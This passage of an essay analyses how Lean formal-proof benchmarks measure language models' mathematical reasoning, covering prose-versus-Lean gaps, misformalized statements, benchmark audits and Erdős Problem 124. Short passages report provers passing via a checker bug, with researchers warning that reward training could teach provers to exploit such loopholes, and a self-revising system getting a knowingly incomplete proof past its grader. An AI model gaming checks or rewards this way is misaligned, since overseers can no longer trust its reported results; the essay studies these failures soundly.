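Their benchmark, Lean-IMO-Bench, has 60 problems in the style of the IMO. The 30 Basic problems go up to medium IMO difficulty, and the 30 Advanced problems go up to the hardest IMO level. The problems come from IMO-ProofBench, an earlier test of informal proofs that Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Lean experts wrote and checked the formal statements by hand.

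Gemini 3.1 Pro made 128 independent attempts at each problem without seeing error messages. In a second run, it also received a correct informal proof of each theorem, so it only had to translate the proof into Lean.

| What Gemini 3.1 Pro received | Basic, pass@128 | Basic, average attempt | Advanced, pass@128 | Advanced, average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | 20.0% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
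| The statement and a correct informal proof | 20.0% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

The pass@128 figures correspond to six Basic problems and one Advanced problem in each run.

In the formula F = V × t, supplying a correct argument for every problem sets V to 1, at least if the model follows what it receives, so any remaining failures belong to t. If missing ideas had caused most of the failures in the first run, the second run should have gone much better. Instead, the number of solved problems didn't change at all. (The totals could hide a swap, with one problem gained and another lost, but not a large improvement.)

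So under these conditions, a model with a valid argument for every Basic problem might still score only 20%. This is good evidence for the view, and it doesn't depend on anyone grading prose.

But some of what the experiment counts as translation is mathematical reasoning, though on a smaller scale than finding the main idea. An olympiad proof skips steps, and a model that can't fill them in lacks some mathematical ability as well as skill in Lean. The supplied proof may also follow a route that is natural on paper but hard to formalize with mathlib.

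The averages for the Advanced set are also weak evidence that ideas sometimes mattered. Gemini proved only one Advanced problem per run, so all its successful attempts in a run were on that problem. An average of 0.2% over 30 problems is roughly 8 successes in 128 attempts at that problem, and 0.8% is roughly 31. If it was the same problem both times, having the proof made an attempt about four times as likely to succeed. This is only one problem, but pass@128 does not show the improvement.

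Kung and colleagues claim more than the control supports when they say that the model can already solve these problems in natural language. They base this on the informal scores of 55.2% on the Basic set and 17.6% on the Advanced set. Human experts did the grading, and the scores are reliable as grades, but Luong and colleagues were testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model than the one that wrote the Lean.

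The figures are also shares of points, not of problems. Each problem is worth 7 points, and each set is worth 210. On the Advanced set, 17.6% is 37 points, enough for at most five complete solutions. On the Basic set, 55.2% is 116 points, enough for at most 16. So the comparison supports the claim for about half of the Basic problems and very few of the Advanced ones.

Newer models do better in prose. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) quotes an expert-graded score of 30.0% on the Advanced set for Gemini 3 Pro, the direct predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with a system in which the model writes, criticizes and repairs its proofs over many calls, at about $9 per problem. An automatic grader produced the 87.6%, whereas people graded the runs that used two earlier Gemini models.

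A single prose attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro at an Advanced problem therefore probably fails more often than not, and the model also had only one attempt at each problem in Lean. On the Advanced problems, it was likely short of both mathematical ideas and skill in Lean. When t is as low as the control suggests, we can't tell from F how much each shortage contributed.

In a further experiment on the Basic set, Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one attempt at each problem but let it revise the proof up to 20 times in response to Lean's error messages. It proved eleven problems, against six with 128 fresh attempts and no messages. Error messages mostly identify faults in the code, but an unproved goal can also expose a false step, so some of the repairs may have been to the mathematics. With the same model, the researchers' full agentic system, which also splits problems into lemmas, proved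 83.3% of the Basic set and 56.7% of the Advanced set. The mathematics can therefore have been too hard for the model in only a few of its original failures on the Basic set.

A model that writes Lean well may still be unable to use such messages. The specialized prover Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved three Basic problems in 128 attempts and only two with the feedback loop.

### Analysis in prose and in Lean

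Olympiad problems are hard to solve even on paper, so when a model fails to prove one in Lean, it is difficult to tell whether it lacked the idea or couldn't translate it. Textbook exercises make this easier to tell, because strong models can usually solve them in prose.

MA-ProofBench, also from June 2026, contains 200 theorems in analysis, 100 from undergraduate textbooks (Level I) and 100 from doctoral qualifying exams (Level II). Experts wrote the formal statements with some help from language models. Three other experts then translated each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and at least two had to approve it.

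GPT-5.5 did best in Lean, proving 16% of Level I theorems and 5% of Level II theorems at pass@8. Pu and colleagues then asked three openly available models for informal proofs of the same theorems, with one attempt each. Each level has 100 theorems, so the counts below are also percentages.

| Model | Level I, informal proofs judged fully correct | Level I, Lean (pass@32) | Level II, informal proofs judged fully correct | Level II, Lean (pass@32) |
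|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, made 32 attempts at each theorem in Lean, or 6,400 in all, and about two succeeded. In prose it made one attempt per theorem. The unequal number of attempts doesn't weaken the result, because it gave the model more chances to succeed in Lean.

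GLM-5.1 is also the best of the three in prose but far behind DeepSeek in Lean. If the informal grades are roughly right, anyone who used F to decide which model reasons better about analysis would choose the wrong one. Pu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's advantage in Lean comes from better knowledge of mathlib and greater skill at handling types and finishing off small remaining goals.

They also sorted a random sample of failed Lean proofs into four classes, using Lean's error messages and their own reading. The sample came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the specialized prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B.

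| Class of failure | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Mathlib hallucination | The proof uses a lemma that doesn't exist, or not under that name |
| Incomplete proof | A goal remains unproved, or the model wrote `sorry` |
| Type error | The proof uses a number that may be infinite where Lean expects an ordinary real |
| Syntax error | Lean can't parse the code |

Hallucinations and incomplete proofs were by far the most common failures. Together they accounted for 80 of DeepSeek-Prover's failures on Level I and 78 on Level II, and for 82 and 62 of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's. Syntax errors were the rarest overall, though DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking made 37 of them on Level II. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed on that level by leaving proofs incomplete, which it did 80 times.

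Pu and colleagues see these results as a problem of grounding in mathlib and of translation. That seems right for syntax errors and most type errors. The two large classes are harder to interpret.

Some hallucinated lemmas are purely Lean mistakes. The lemma exists, but the model did not open its *namespace*, the prefix under which mathlib files it. In other cases the model made up a plausible name for a result it needed. That result may be true and easy to prove, it may be false, or it may be the hard part of the problem. In prose, the same step might read "by a standard result", and a grader could well accept it.

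Incomplete proofs have a similar range. A model may use `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, on a nonlinear inequality that another tactic would have proved. But Pu and colleagues also found models writing `sorry` to get past "substantial logical leaps", and we can't tell from the code whether the model knew how to justify them. The classes describe where a proof broke down, so we'd have to know what was missing from Gemini's 80 unfinished proofs before blaming Lean.

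FormalProofBench, from March 2026, doesn't settle this either. It has 200 problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, and its conditions are more generous, letting models search mathlib, run their code and see the errors over up to 40 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 33.5% of the theorems, and the next best model, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 18.5%. Ravi and colleagues conclude that formalization is still a major bottleneck, but they report no informal scores and don't count mathematical errors and Lean errors separately. They leave a comparison with and without an informal proof to future work. Both of the failures they print in full had the right strategy, but two chosen examples can't show how common that is among the rest.

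Some of the results would be surprising if the score mainly measured mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 8.0% with its reasoning mode off and 3.0% with it on. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 12.5%, while the larger GPT-5 Mini scored 7.0%. These gaps are only ten or eleven problems, so chance may explain part of them. The models' working habits probably explain some too. Ravi and colleagues saw models use up their turns repeatedly searching for lemmas that don't exist, and a model that never submitted a proof for a problem scored zero on it, however good its idea was.

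### Doubts about the prose proofs

Someone who trusts only machine-checked proofs would reply that the gap between prose and Lean results measures difficulty with Lean only if the prose proofs were valid, and Lean was used to check whether they were.

The reply has some force against MA-ProofBench, where GPT-5.5 graded the informal proofs and Pu and colleagues report no human check of its grades. Such graders can be lenient. Dang and colleagues examined the automatic grader that Luong and colleagues built for IMO-ProofBench, using 1,000 solutions that human experts had already marked out of 7. The grader gave 6 or 7 to 31.7% of the solutions that the experts had given 5 or less, even though it had a reference solution to compare them with.

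If GPT-5.5 accepted every valid proof and 31.7% of the invalid ones, about 85 of GLM-5.1's 90 accepted proofs on Level I would be valid, since 85 + 0.317 × 15 is about 90. On Level II, about 63 of GLM-5.1's 75 accepted proofs would be valid. Only about 15 of Qwen's 42 on Level II would be, because most of Qwen's proofs would be invalid and the grader would accept nearly a third of those.

This calculation is rough because the error rate comes from a different grader, an older model and much harder problems. But GPT-5.5 would have to grade far more leniently than that rate suggests to explain GLM-5.1 scoring 90 in prose and 1 in Lean. For weaker models on harder problems, the informal score might be mostly grading error.

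Graders are least reliable when a model has revised its proof to satisfy them. Dang and colleagues studied a system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites a solution until its own grader accepts it five times in a row. One problem asked for all functions with a certain property, and the expected answer was f(x) = 1/x. Gemini's solution ruled out other functions only among those that never take the same value twice. The grader accepted it even though Gemini had written in the solution that it had been unable to prove the remaining case.

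When Dang and colleagues ran the grader on this solution 20 more times, it accepted the solution 6 times. After they deleted the admission, the grader never accepted the solution. They think the admission led the grader to check only the partial claims, which were true, and to ignore that they didn't add up to a proof. In Lean, the missing case would have remained an unproved goal. The informal proofs for MA-ProofBench were single attempts that nobody had revised against the grader, so they were less exposed to this failure.

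The other part of the reply is that trouble in Lean can reveal a real gap in the argument. People noticed that GPT-4's solution to the 2022 olympiad problem was missing a step when they formalized a proof of the same theorem. If a model writes "it follows easily that" in prose and then gets stuck on the same step in Lean, the prose grade, rather than the Lean failure, may be misleading.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives some idea of how much difficulty remains when models have little notation to learn. Models wrote proofs in a deliberately small formal language, much simpler than Lean, and a program converted the proofs so that Athena, another proof system, could check them. The researchers scored the proofs as written and again after a program had repaired superficial slips in syntax and formatting. The repairs raised Gemini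 3.1 Pro's success rate from 0.55 to 0.71 and GPT-5.2's from 0.26 to 0.39.

The slips therefore explain about a third of Gemini's failures (16 of the 45 missing points) and less than a fifth of GPT-5.2's (13 of 74). Other formal mistakes may have caused some of the rest, since the program repaired only certain kinds. Still, most failures remained after the repairs, even though the language has no large library to search. Writing out every step of an argument seems hard in itself for these models, and part of that difficulty is mathematical.

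The view is right when models write Lean without seeing its error messages, because a low F is then very weak evidence about whether the model understood the problem. A failure is more informative if the model could read those messages, mathlib covers the subject, and the same goal stays open after many revisions. The model then most likely doesn't know how to prove the step, even if its prose makes the step sound easy.

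## The view that a checked proof may prove the wrong statement

Both views assume that the formal statement matches the problem. The kernel can't check this, and the person or program that wrote the statement may have made a mistake. A model can then earn credit for proving an easier theorem than the one in the problem, or fail because the statement it was given is false.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) argue for this view in detail in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. They follow a benchmark problem through five stages: the source text, its translation into Lean, the model's proof, the kernel's check and the calculation of the score. Only the kernel's check gives mathematical certainty. A textbook exercise may itself be wrong, a translator may leave out a condition, and the software around the kernel may count a proof that the kernel never checked. A formal pass rate (F) is therefore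 only as valid as the statements used and the procedure for accepting proofs.

### How a statement goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to leave something out. A problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad takes 997 points in the plane, colors the midpoint of every two of them red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, originally stated it like this:

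```
theorem apmo_1991_p2 (points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) :
    (red_points points).card ≥ 1991
```

The first line assigns a point in the plane to each of 997 labels, but all the labels could get the same point. There would then be only one midpoint, so the theorem is false and no prover could prove it. A later version adds the hypothesis `Function.Injective points`, which requires different labels to get different points.

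An omission can also make a theorem trivial. One exercise asks for a proof that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p that divides the order of the group.) The conclusion in Lean was

```
∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

which doesn't require p to divide 312, or even to be prime. Take p = 5. The largest power of 5 that divides 312 is 1, so the Sylow subgroup contains only the identity element, and that subgroup is normal in every group.

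Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that leaving something out typically makes a problem easier, which is true when the omission is from the conclusion, as in the exercise about groups. But leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem cover more cases, so it is at least as hard to prove and sometimes false, as with the 997 points.

A translator can also drop part of the question. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides a, b and c of a triangle, and then asks when equality occurs. In several versions of miniF2F the conclusion is only the inequality, which in ordinary notation is

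a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

A version from Harmonic adds that the expression is zero exactly when the three sides are equal. Without that addition, a model can get full credit for a Lean proof that solves only half of the olympiad problem.

Other mistakes come from the way Lean treats numbers. The smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5, and one benchmark stated this as

```
theorem omni_theorem_2926 : IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5
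```

Nothing here specifies fractions, so Lean treats all the numbers as natural numbers. Division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so 1/2 and 5/9 are both 0. The condition becomes 0 < n/9, and the smallest n that satisfies it is 9.

Subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at zero, can even reverse a claim. A problem in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 statements, compares two sets:

```
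{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

On paper, b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, so the second set is 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, .... The first set is the same without the 1, so it lies inside the second. In Lean, b = 2 gives 4 − 8 = 0 and then 0 + 5 = 5, and b = 1, 3 and 4 also give 5. The second set therefore starts at 5 and lacks 2, which is in the first set, so the statement that the first set lies inside the second is false.

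Lean also gives a value to division by zero. In mathlib, x/0 = 0 for every real number x, because a function in Lean needs a value for every input. Someone might formalize the fact that 1/x = 0 has no real solution as

```
theorem no_solution : ¬ ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
```

This is false in Lean, where x = 0 is a solution. The square root of a negative real number is also 0 in mathlib. These conventions are harmless if the writer remembers to add hypotheses such as x ≠ 0.

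Sometimes the error comes from the source text rather than the translation. A problem in ProverBench, a collection of 325 statements released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, concerns the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Substituting u = y − 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, and the standard formula for its solutions is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source text swaps u and x in this formula. For the solution x = 0 and y = 1, the swapped formula would make √3 a power of 2 + √3, which it isn't. The Lean version copies this error and also omits the definition of u.

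### A theorem that is true for the wrong reason

A formal statement can also be vacuous, meaning that its hypotheses contradict each other, and a prover can then prove it without doing the intended mathematics. Another FormalMath problem shows how this happens. It takes a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ.

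For n = 1 the sum is just a₁, so a₁ = 2. For n = 2 we have a₁ + a₂ = 4, so a₂ = 2. Similarly, a₃ = 6 and a₄ = 12. Each of these terms is divisible by its position in the sequence.

The general proof needs an idea, which is to count strings of zeros and ones. There are 2ⁿ such strings of length n. Each is a shortest block repeated a whole number of times, and the length d of that block divides n. Let b_d be the number of strings of length d that aren't repetitions of anything shorter. Then the b_d for all the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ, as the a_d do. These sums determine the terms one after another, so aₙ = bₙ. If a string of length n isn't a repetition, repeatedly moving its first digit to the end produces n different strings, none of which is a repetition. The bₙ strings therefore fall into groups of n, so n divides aₙ.

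Here is the Lean statement with slightly updated notation, followed by a complete proof:

```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

The hypothesis `ha` should cover only positive n, but it covers every natural number, including 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum for n = 0 has no terms and equals 0. The right side is 2⁰ = 1, so the hypothesis implies that 0 = 1. The proof uses the n = 0 case, and `simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions, derives the contradiction. This completes the proof because anything follows from a contradiction.

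The kernel is right to accept this because no sequence satisfies the theorem's hypothesis, which makes the theorem vacuously true. Requiring n to be positive in `ha` would restore the original problem.

An early version of CombiBench had the same kind of fault in a problem from the 2011 IMO shortlist. The problem is about an infinite word with minimal period N, and the Lean version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no number smaller than N is a period. But 0 is smaller than N and is a period of every word, because shifting a word by 0 places doesn't change it, so the requirement can never be met. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives this contradiction and then concludes the theorem from it. Anyone grading a prose solution would have read "minimal period" in its intended sense and given this argument no credit.

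### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such faults in Lean statements on a large scale. One of them finds subtractions a − b of natural numbers, tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses, and reports the subtraction if it can't. Others check division and square roots in a similar way. Some try to prove that a statement is faulty, either by finding values that refute the theorem or by deriving a contradiction from its hypotheses. If they succeed, they produce a certificate of the fault that a machine can check.

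The researchers ran the programs on 13 published variants of five benchmarks and got 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a certificate. The table gives the totals for each benchmark across its variants.

| Benchmark | Variants | Statements, counting each variant | Findings | Findings with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
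| ProofNet (undergraduate textbook exercises) | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

The researchers warn that 4,833 findings in 10,318 formal statements do not mean that nearly half the statements are wrong, because the variants overlap. Two of the seven miniF2F variants contain the same statements divided differently into training and test problems, so each of their 74 findings counts twice. One statement can also produce several findings, which is why ProverBench has more findings than statements.

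Most findings are only warnings. A program may report a division by b because it didn't recognize why b can't be zero. The researchers checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real problems and 13 false alarms. The number of warnings is also a poor measure of the number of errors. In one Lean 4 version of miniF2F, certified faults fell from 13 to 6 between an earlier snapshot and a later one that included corrections, but findings rose from 79 to 135.

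Half of the certified findings, 199 in all, are axioms declared in ProverBench's files. An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof, so a prover could cite it instead of working out a proof. That's a serious weakness in a test, but it doesn't mean that 199 problems are mistranslated. In the full FormalMath collection, which has no such axioms, at most 141 of the 5,560 statements (2.5%) have a certified fault.

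However, the programs miss faults that depend on meaning, such as a statement that leaves out the equality case of an inequality, because they never compare the Lean code with the original problem. The researchers also had language models make this comparison on 92 problems with known errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. So we know that all five benchmarks contain faults, but not how common they are.

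### What faulty statements do to a score

Ammanamanchi and colleagues then took 20 statements with certified faults from four datasets, corrected them by hand, and ran two small provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the flawed statements, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two.

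The zeros were inevitable, so only the small rise in scores after the corrections is informative. Most of the corrected problems were still too hard for these provers, so the faults had lowered their scores by only two or three points out of 20, less than they would have lowered a stronger prover's score.

Weakened statements can raise provers' scores. ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, repairs some statements that were easier than the textbook exercises. The researchers report that the provers they tested scored lower after these repairs, but give no figures.

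The two effects can cancel out, but the balance depends on the prover. Suppose that a share u of the statements is unprovable and a share w is so weak that the prover solves all of them. If it solves a share s of the faithful statements, its score is

F = (1 − u − w)s + w.

If every statement were faithful and the repaired ones were as hard as the rest, the score would be s. The faults therefore change the score by w(1 − s) − us. If u and w are both 5%, a prover with s = 50% still scores 50%. But the faults raise a weak prover's score from 10% to 14% and lower a strong one's from 90% to 86%, which narrows the gap between them from 80 points to 72.

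### Proofs that the kernel never checked

Even when the formal statement is faithful, a software error can cause a proof to be wrongly counted as accepted. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug could make Lean report success for a theorem that had not gone through the kernel in the normal way. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, this bug let through at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench.

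Three proofs hardly change a score, since each of the 244 problems in miniF2F's test set is worth only 0.4 points. The researchers are more worried about the effect on training, because developers train provers by rewarding accepted proofs. A proof that only appears to pass gets the same reward as a real one, so training can reinforce whatever triggers the bug. The researchers expect provers trained this way to find any loophole that raises their reward.

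Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and a stricter checking tool, comparator, which came out later, allows only a conservative set of axioms and rejects tactics that rely on more than the kernel. Some groups use several safeguards together. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures, a collection of research problems in Lean, check solutions with the kernel, comparator and a similar tool called SafeVerify, and also inspect them by hand (*Formal Conjectures*, 2026).

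It is easier to deal with a checker that accepts a bad proof than with a formal statement that misstates the problem. Anyone with the old proof files can run them again with better tools and throw out the bad ones, but those tools can't check whether a statement expresses the intended problem.

### Erdős Problem 124

The difference between a problem and its formal statement got wide attention in late 2025 because of a question from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left behind many unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. Another mathematician, Boris Alexeev, chose several of the open ones that already had Lean statements in Formal Conjectures and ran Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, on them overnight. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Alexeev recalls waking up to an email saying that Aristotle had solved Problem 124.

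The problem is about sums of powers. Take some different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 are an example, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each number has its own list of powers, starting with 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. For example, 25 = (1 + 3 + 9) + (1 + 4) + 7.

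The answer is yes, and the proof is short. We go through the powers from all the lists in increasing order. Let x be the next power and S the sum of the powers already used. If we can already make every integer from 0 to S, and x is at most S + 1, then adding x lets us make every integer from 0 to S + x. So it's enough to show that x never exceeds S + 1.

Let d be one of the numbers and let dᵐ be its smallest unused power. Its used powers are 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹, and they add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1). Since x is the smallest unused power of all, dᵐ is at least x, so the used powers of d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the numbers d₁, …, dᵣ gives

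S ≥ (x − 1) · (1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)) ≥ x − 1.

So every whole number is such a sum, not just every sufficiently large one.

Erdős had also asked a harder question in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li, where the sums could not use the smallest powers. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives the current Lean statements of both versions. In the harder one, each list starts at dᵏ for some k of at least 1, and the numbers d₁, …, dᵣ have no common factor. The short proof fails at its first step in this version. With 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, for example, the smallest available power is 3, so no sum equals 1 or 2.

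In a discussion among Lean users, Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the easier question in two problem collections in 1997. But he put its difficulty at the level of a mathematical competition, and noted that the proof appeared to settle nothing about the harder version. He speculated that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind in 1997 and written it down wrongly. He also doubted that anyone had seriously tried the easier one in nearly thirty years, and he hadn't tried it himself.

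Ammanamanchi and colleagues are only partly right to count this as a misformalization that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Erdős himself published the easier question. If there was a mistake, it was probably his, and a person working from the 1997 text would have found the same easy argument.

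Someone had to look up the sources, compare the two versions and judge which one mattered, because the kernel couldn't have settled any of this. Kevin Buzzard asked for this checking in the same discussion, before anyone got excited about the result.

### Misformalizations in Formal Conjectures

Alexeev wrote that misformalization is "a big issue" and more frequent than he had expected. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures, a collection that Google DeepMind released in May 2025, have kept a record of misformalizations. The collection has grown to 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems. *Formal Conjectures* sorts the 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed into six types.

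| Type | What went wrong | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Lean parsed the code differently from how the writer meant it | 9 |
| Semantic | The writer overlooked how Lean defines a type or an operation | 103 |
| Misrepresentation | The writer changed the content, for example by omitting a hypothesis that the source states | 140 |
| Implicit convention | The source left a condition for experts to supply | 23 |
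| Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it in print | 15 |
| Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error | 1 |

The first three types are translation errors and make up 252 of the 291 cases. A typical semantic error was in the definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd. In mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition. A syntactic error in another problem was a misplaced bracket. The problem is to determine whether f(n)/n has an infinite upper limit, but the misplaced bracket caused Lean to take the upper limit of the claim "f(n)/n is infinite".

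The only mathematical error was in Erdős Problem 728. The published text left out an upper bound, which made the problem trivial.

These are only the faults that someone found and fixed, so 291 out of 7,559 isn't an error rate either. A better estimate comes from an audit of 100 statements that the maintainers drew at random from everything except the open problems. The audit found 14 of them unfaithful. Seven were slightly different problems at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

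The maintainers call 14% a lower bound. The share may well be higher among research problems, because half of the sample was supporting statements such as sanity checks, most of which already had proofs.

The faults still had little effect on the scores. Four unprovable statements limit a prover to 96%, and three weakened ones can add at most three points. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of the 100 statements without running Lean, and 68.0% with access to Lean and other tools. Access to the tools therefore changed the score several times more than all 14 faults could have.

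### Is it enough to review the statements?

People who favor formal scores can reasonably reply that a statement is usually a few lines long, and one careful review of it serves every proof submitted for it. A prose proof can run to many pages, and each new one needs its own review. In a post on the blog that published Alexeev's article, Buzzard says that once Lean has accepted the proofs, people only need to check the translation of the statements. He still calls this check "an important part of the process".

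Reviewing formal statements takes much less human work than grading prose proofs. At Zheng and colleagues' estimate of seven and a half minutes per statement, one person could review all 488 statements in miniF2F in about 61 hours. Running a prover 8,192 times on each of the 244 test problems produces almost two million proofs. Nobody would grade that many prose proofs by hand, but even one proof per problem from each of twenty models would make 4,880 to grade.

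It also helps that people can review a statement before anyone has a proof, when nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit one. In 2026, mathematicians used statements already in Formal Conjectures to confirm two major results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, the Lean version of the proof also used the collection's statement, with changes only to technical details and notation.

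Provers can also help with the review. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and the results mostly expose misformalizations. Aristotle exposed one when Alexeev tried to formalize a 1994 counterexample to Erdős Problem 56 that had one parameter equal to 212. It found a trivial counterexample with numbers as small as 2, because the statement lacked a hypothesis that the source had left partly implicit.

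This method works best for statements that are false or trivial. If a statement is slightly weaker than the original but still hard to prove, its proof looks like any other, and nothing prompts anyone to reread the statement.

The audit of 100 statements also shows that a single review by qualified people leaves many errors. Every contribution to Formal Conjectures must pass review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and outside experts checked the initial set before its release. At least 14 of the 100 statements were still unfaithful, even though reviewing statements takes far less work than reviewing proofs.

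Long chains of definitions are one reason. Robin Hartshorne conjectured in 1974 that certain geometric objects, vector bundles of rank 2 on projective spaces of dimension 7 or more, always split into simpler ones. The Lean version looks short:

```
theorem hartshorne_conjecture (n : ℕ) (hn : 7 ≤ n)
    (F : VectorBundles (ProjectiveSpace (Fin (n + 1)) (Spec (.of ℂ))))
    (hF : F.rank = 2) : Nonempty (F.Splitting (Fin 2))
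```

A reviewer also has to check the definitions of `VectorBundles`, `rank` and `Splitting`, and the definitions that those use. If the library lacks a concept, someone has to define it. Formal Conjectures has 251 files of definitions and lemmas that mathlib didn't have.

The maintainers therefore ask contributors to test new definitions by proving simple facts about them. For instance, trying to prove that 1 + x has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of such polynomials. More than a third of the statements in the collection are tests or basic facts of this kind. They make the review more reliable, but it then takes much longer than reading a few lines.

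Familiar words can also mislead reviewers. Erdős Problem 274 concerns whether a group can be divided into several shifted copies of subgroups, all of different sizes. The original Lean version used mathlib's `Partition`, which for subgroups only requires the pieces to *generate* the whole group, not to cover it. The even numbers and the multiples of 3 generate all the integers, because 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1. A reviewer who knew the mathematics but not this definition could easily have approved the statement.

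Sometimes the source doesn't settle what the statement should be. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes wrote problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. For Problem 978, repeated attempts to write a Lean statement showed that the original question needed several more conditions. A reviewer who only compared the Lean code with the original text would have approved an accurate translation that lacked those conditions.

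Contest problems rarely have this trouble, because organizers check the wording and many contestants read it closely. The defenders' reply is therefore more convincing for miniF2F and PutnamBench than for research problems.

A review also applies only to the version reviewed. Mathlib changes constantly, and an update to a definition can change what a statement means without anyone editing the statement. Different groups also correct their own copies of a benchmark. The audit of five benchmarks included seven variants of miniF2F, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that papers often don't specify the variant used.

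Freezing a version makes scores comparable but also preserves its mistakes. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures never correct a published snapshot and put fixes into the next one, so anyone who tests a prover on the original 100 statements still gives it four that it can't prove.

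## How much of the gap comes from unsound reasoning

A model's final-answer accuracy (A) can be much higher than its formal pass rate (F) because it reaches right answers through bad arguments, because it can't turn good arguments into Lean, or because some formal statements are faulty. The valid-proof rate (V), the share of problems for which graders accept the model's prose proof, helps to separate these causes:

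A − F = (A − V) + (V − F).

A − V is the share of problems with a right answer but an argument that graders rejected. V − F is the net loss in going from prose to Lean.

### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, once in prose and once in Lean, with these results.

| Prose solution | Lean proof accepted | No accepted Lean proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid argument | 25 | 40 | 65 |
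| Right answer, invalid argument | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Here A is 80%, V is 65% and F is 30%. Of the 50-point gap between A and F, 15 points come from invalid arguments and 35 from the loss between prose and Lean. If the graders had accepted only 40 prose proofs, V would be 40%, and the same gap would split into 40 points for invalid arguments and 10 for the loss between prose and Lean.

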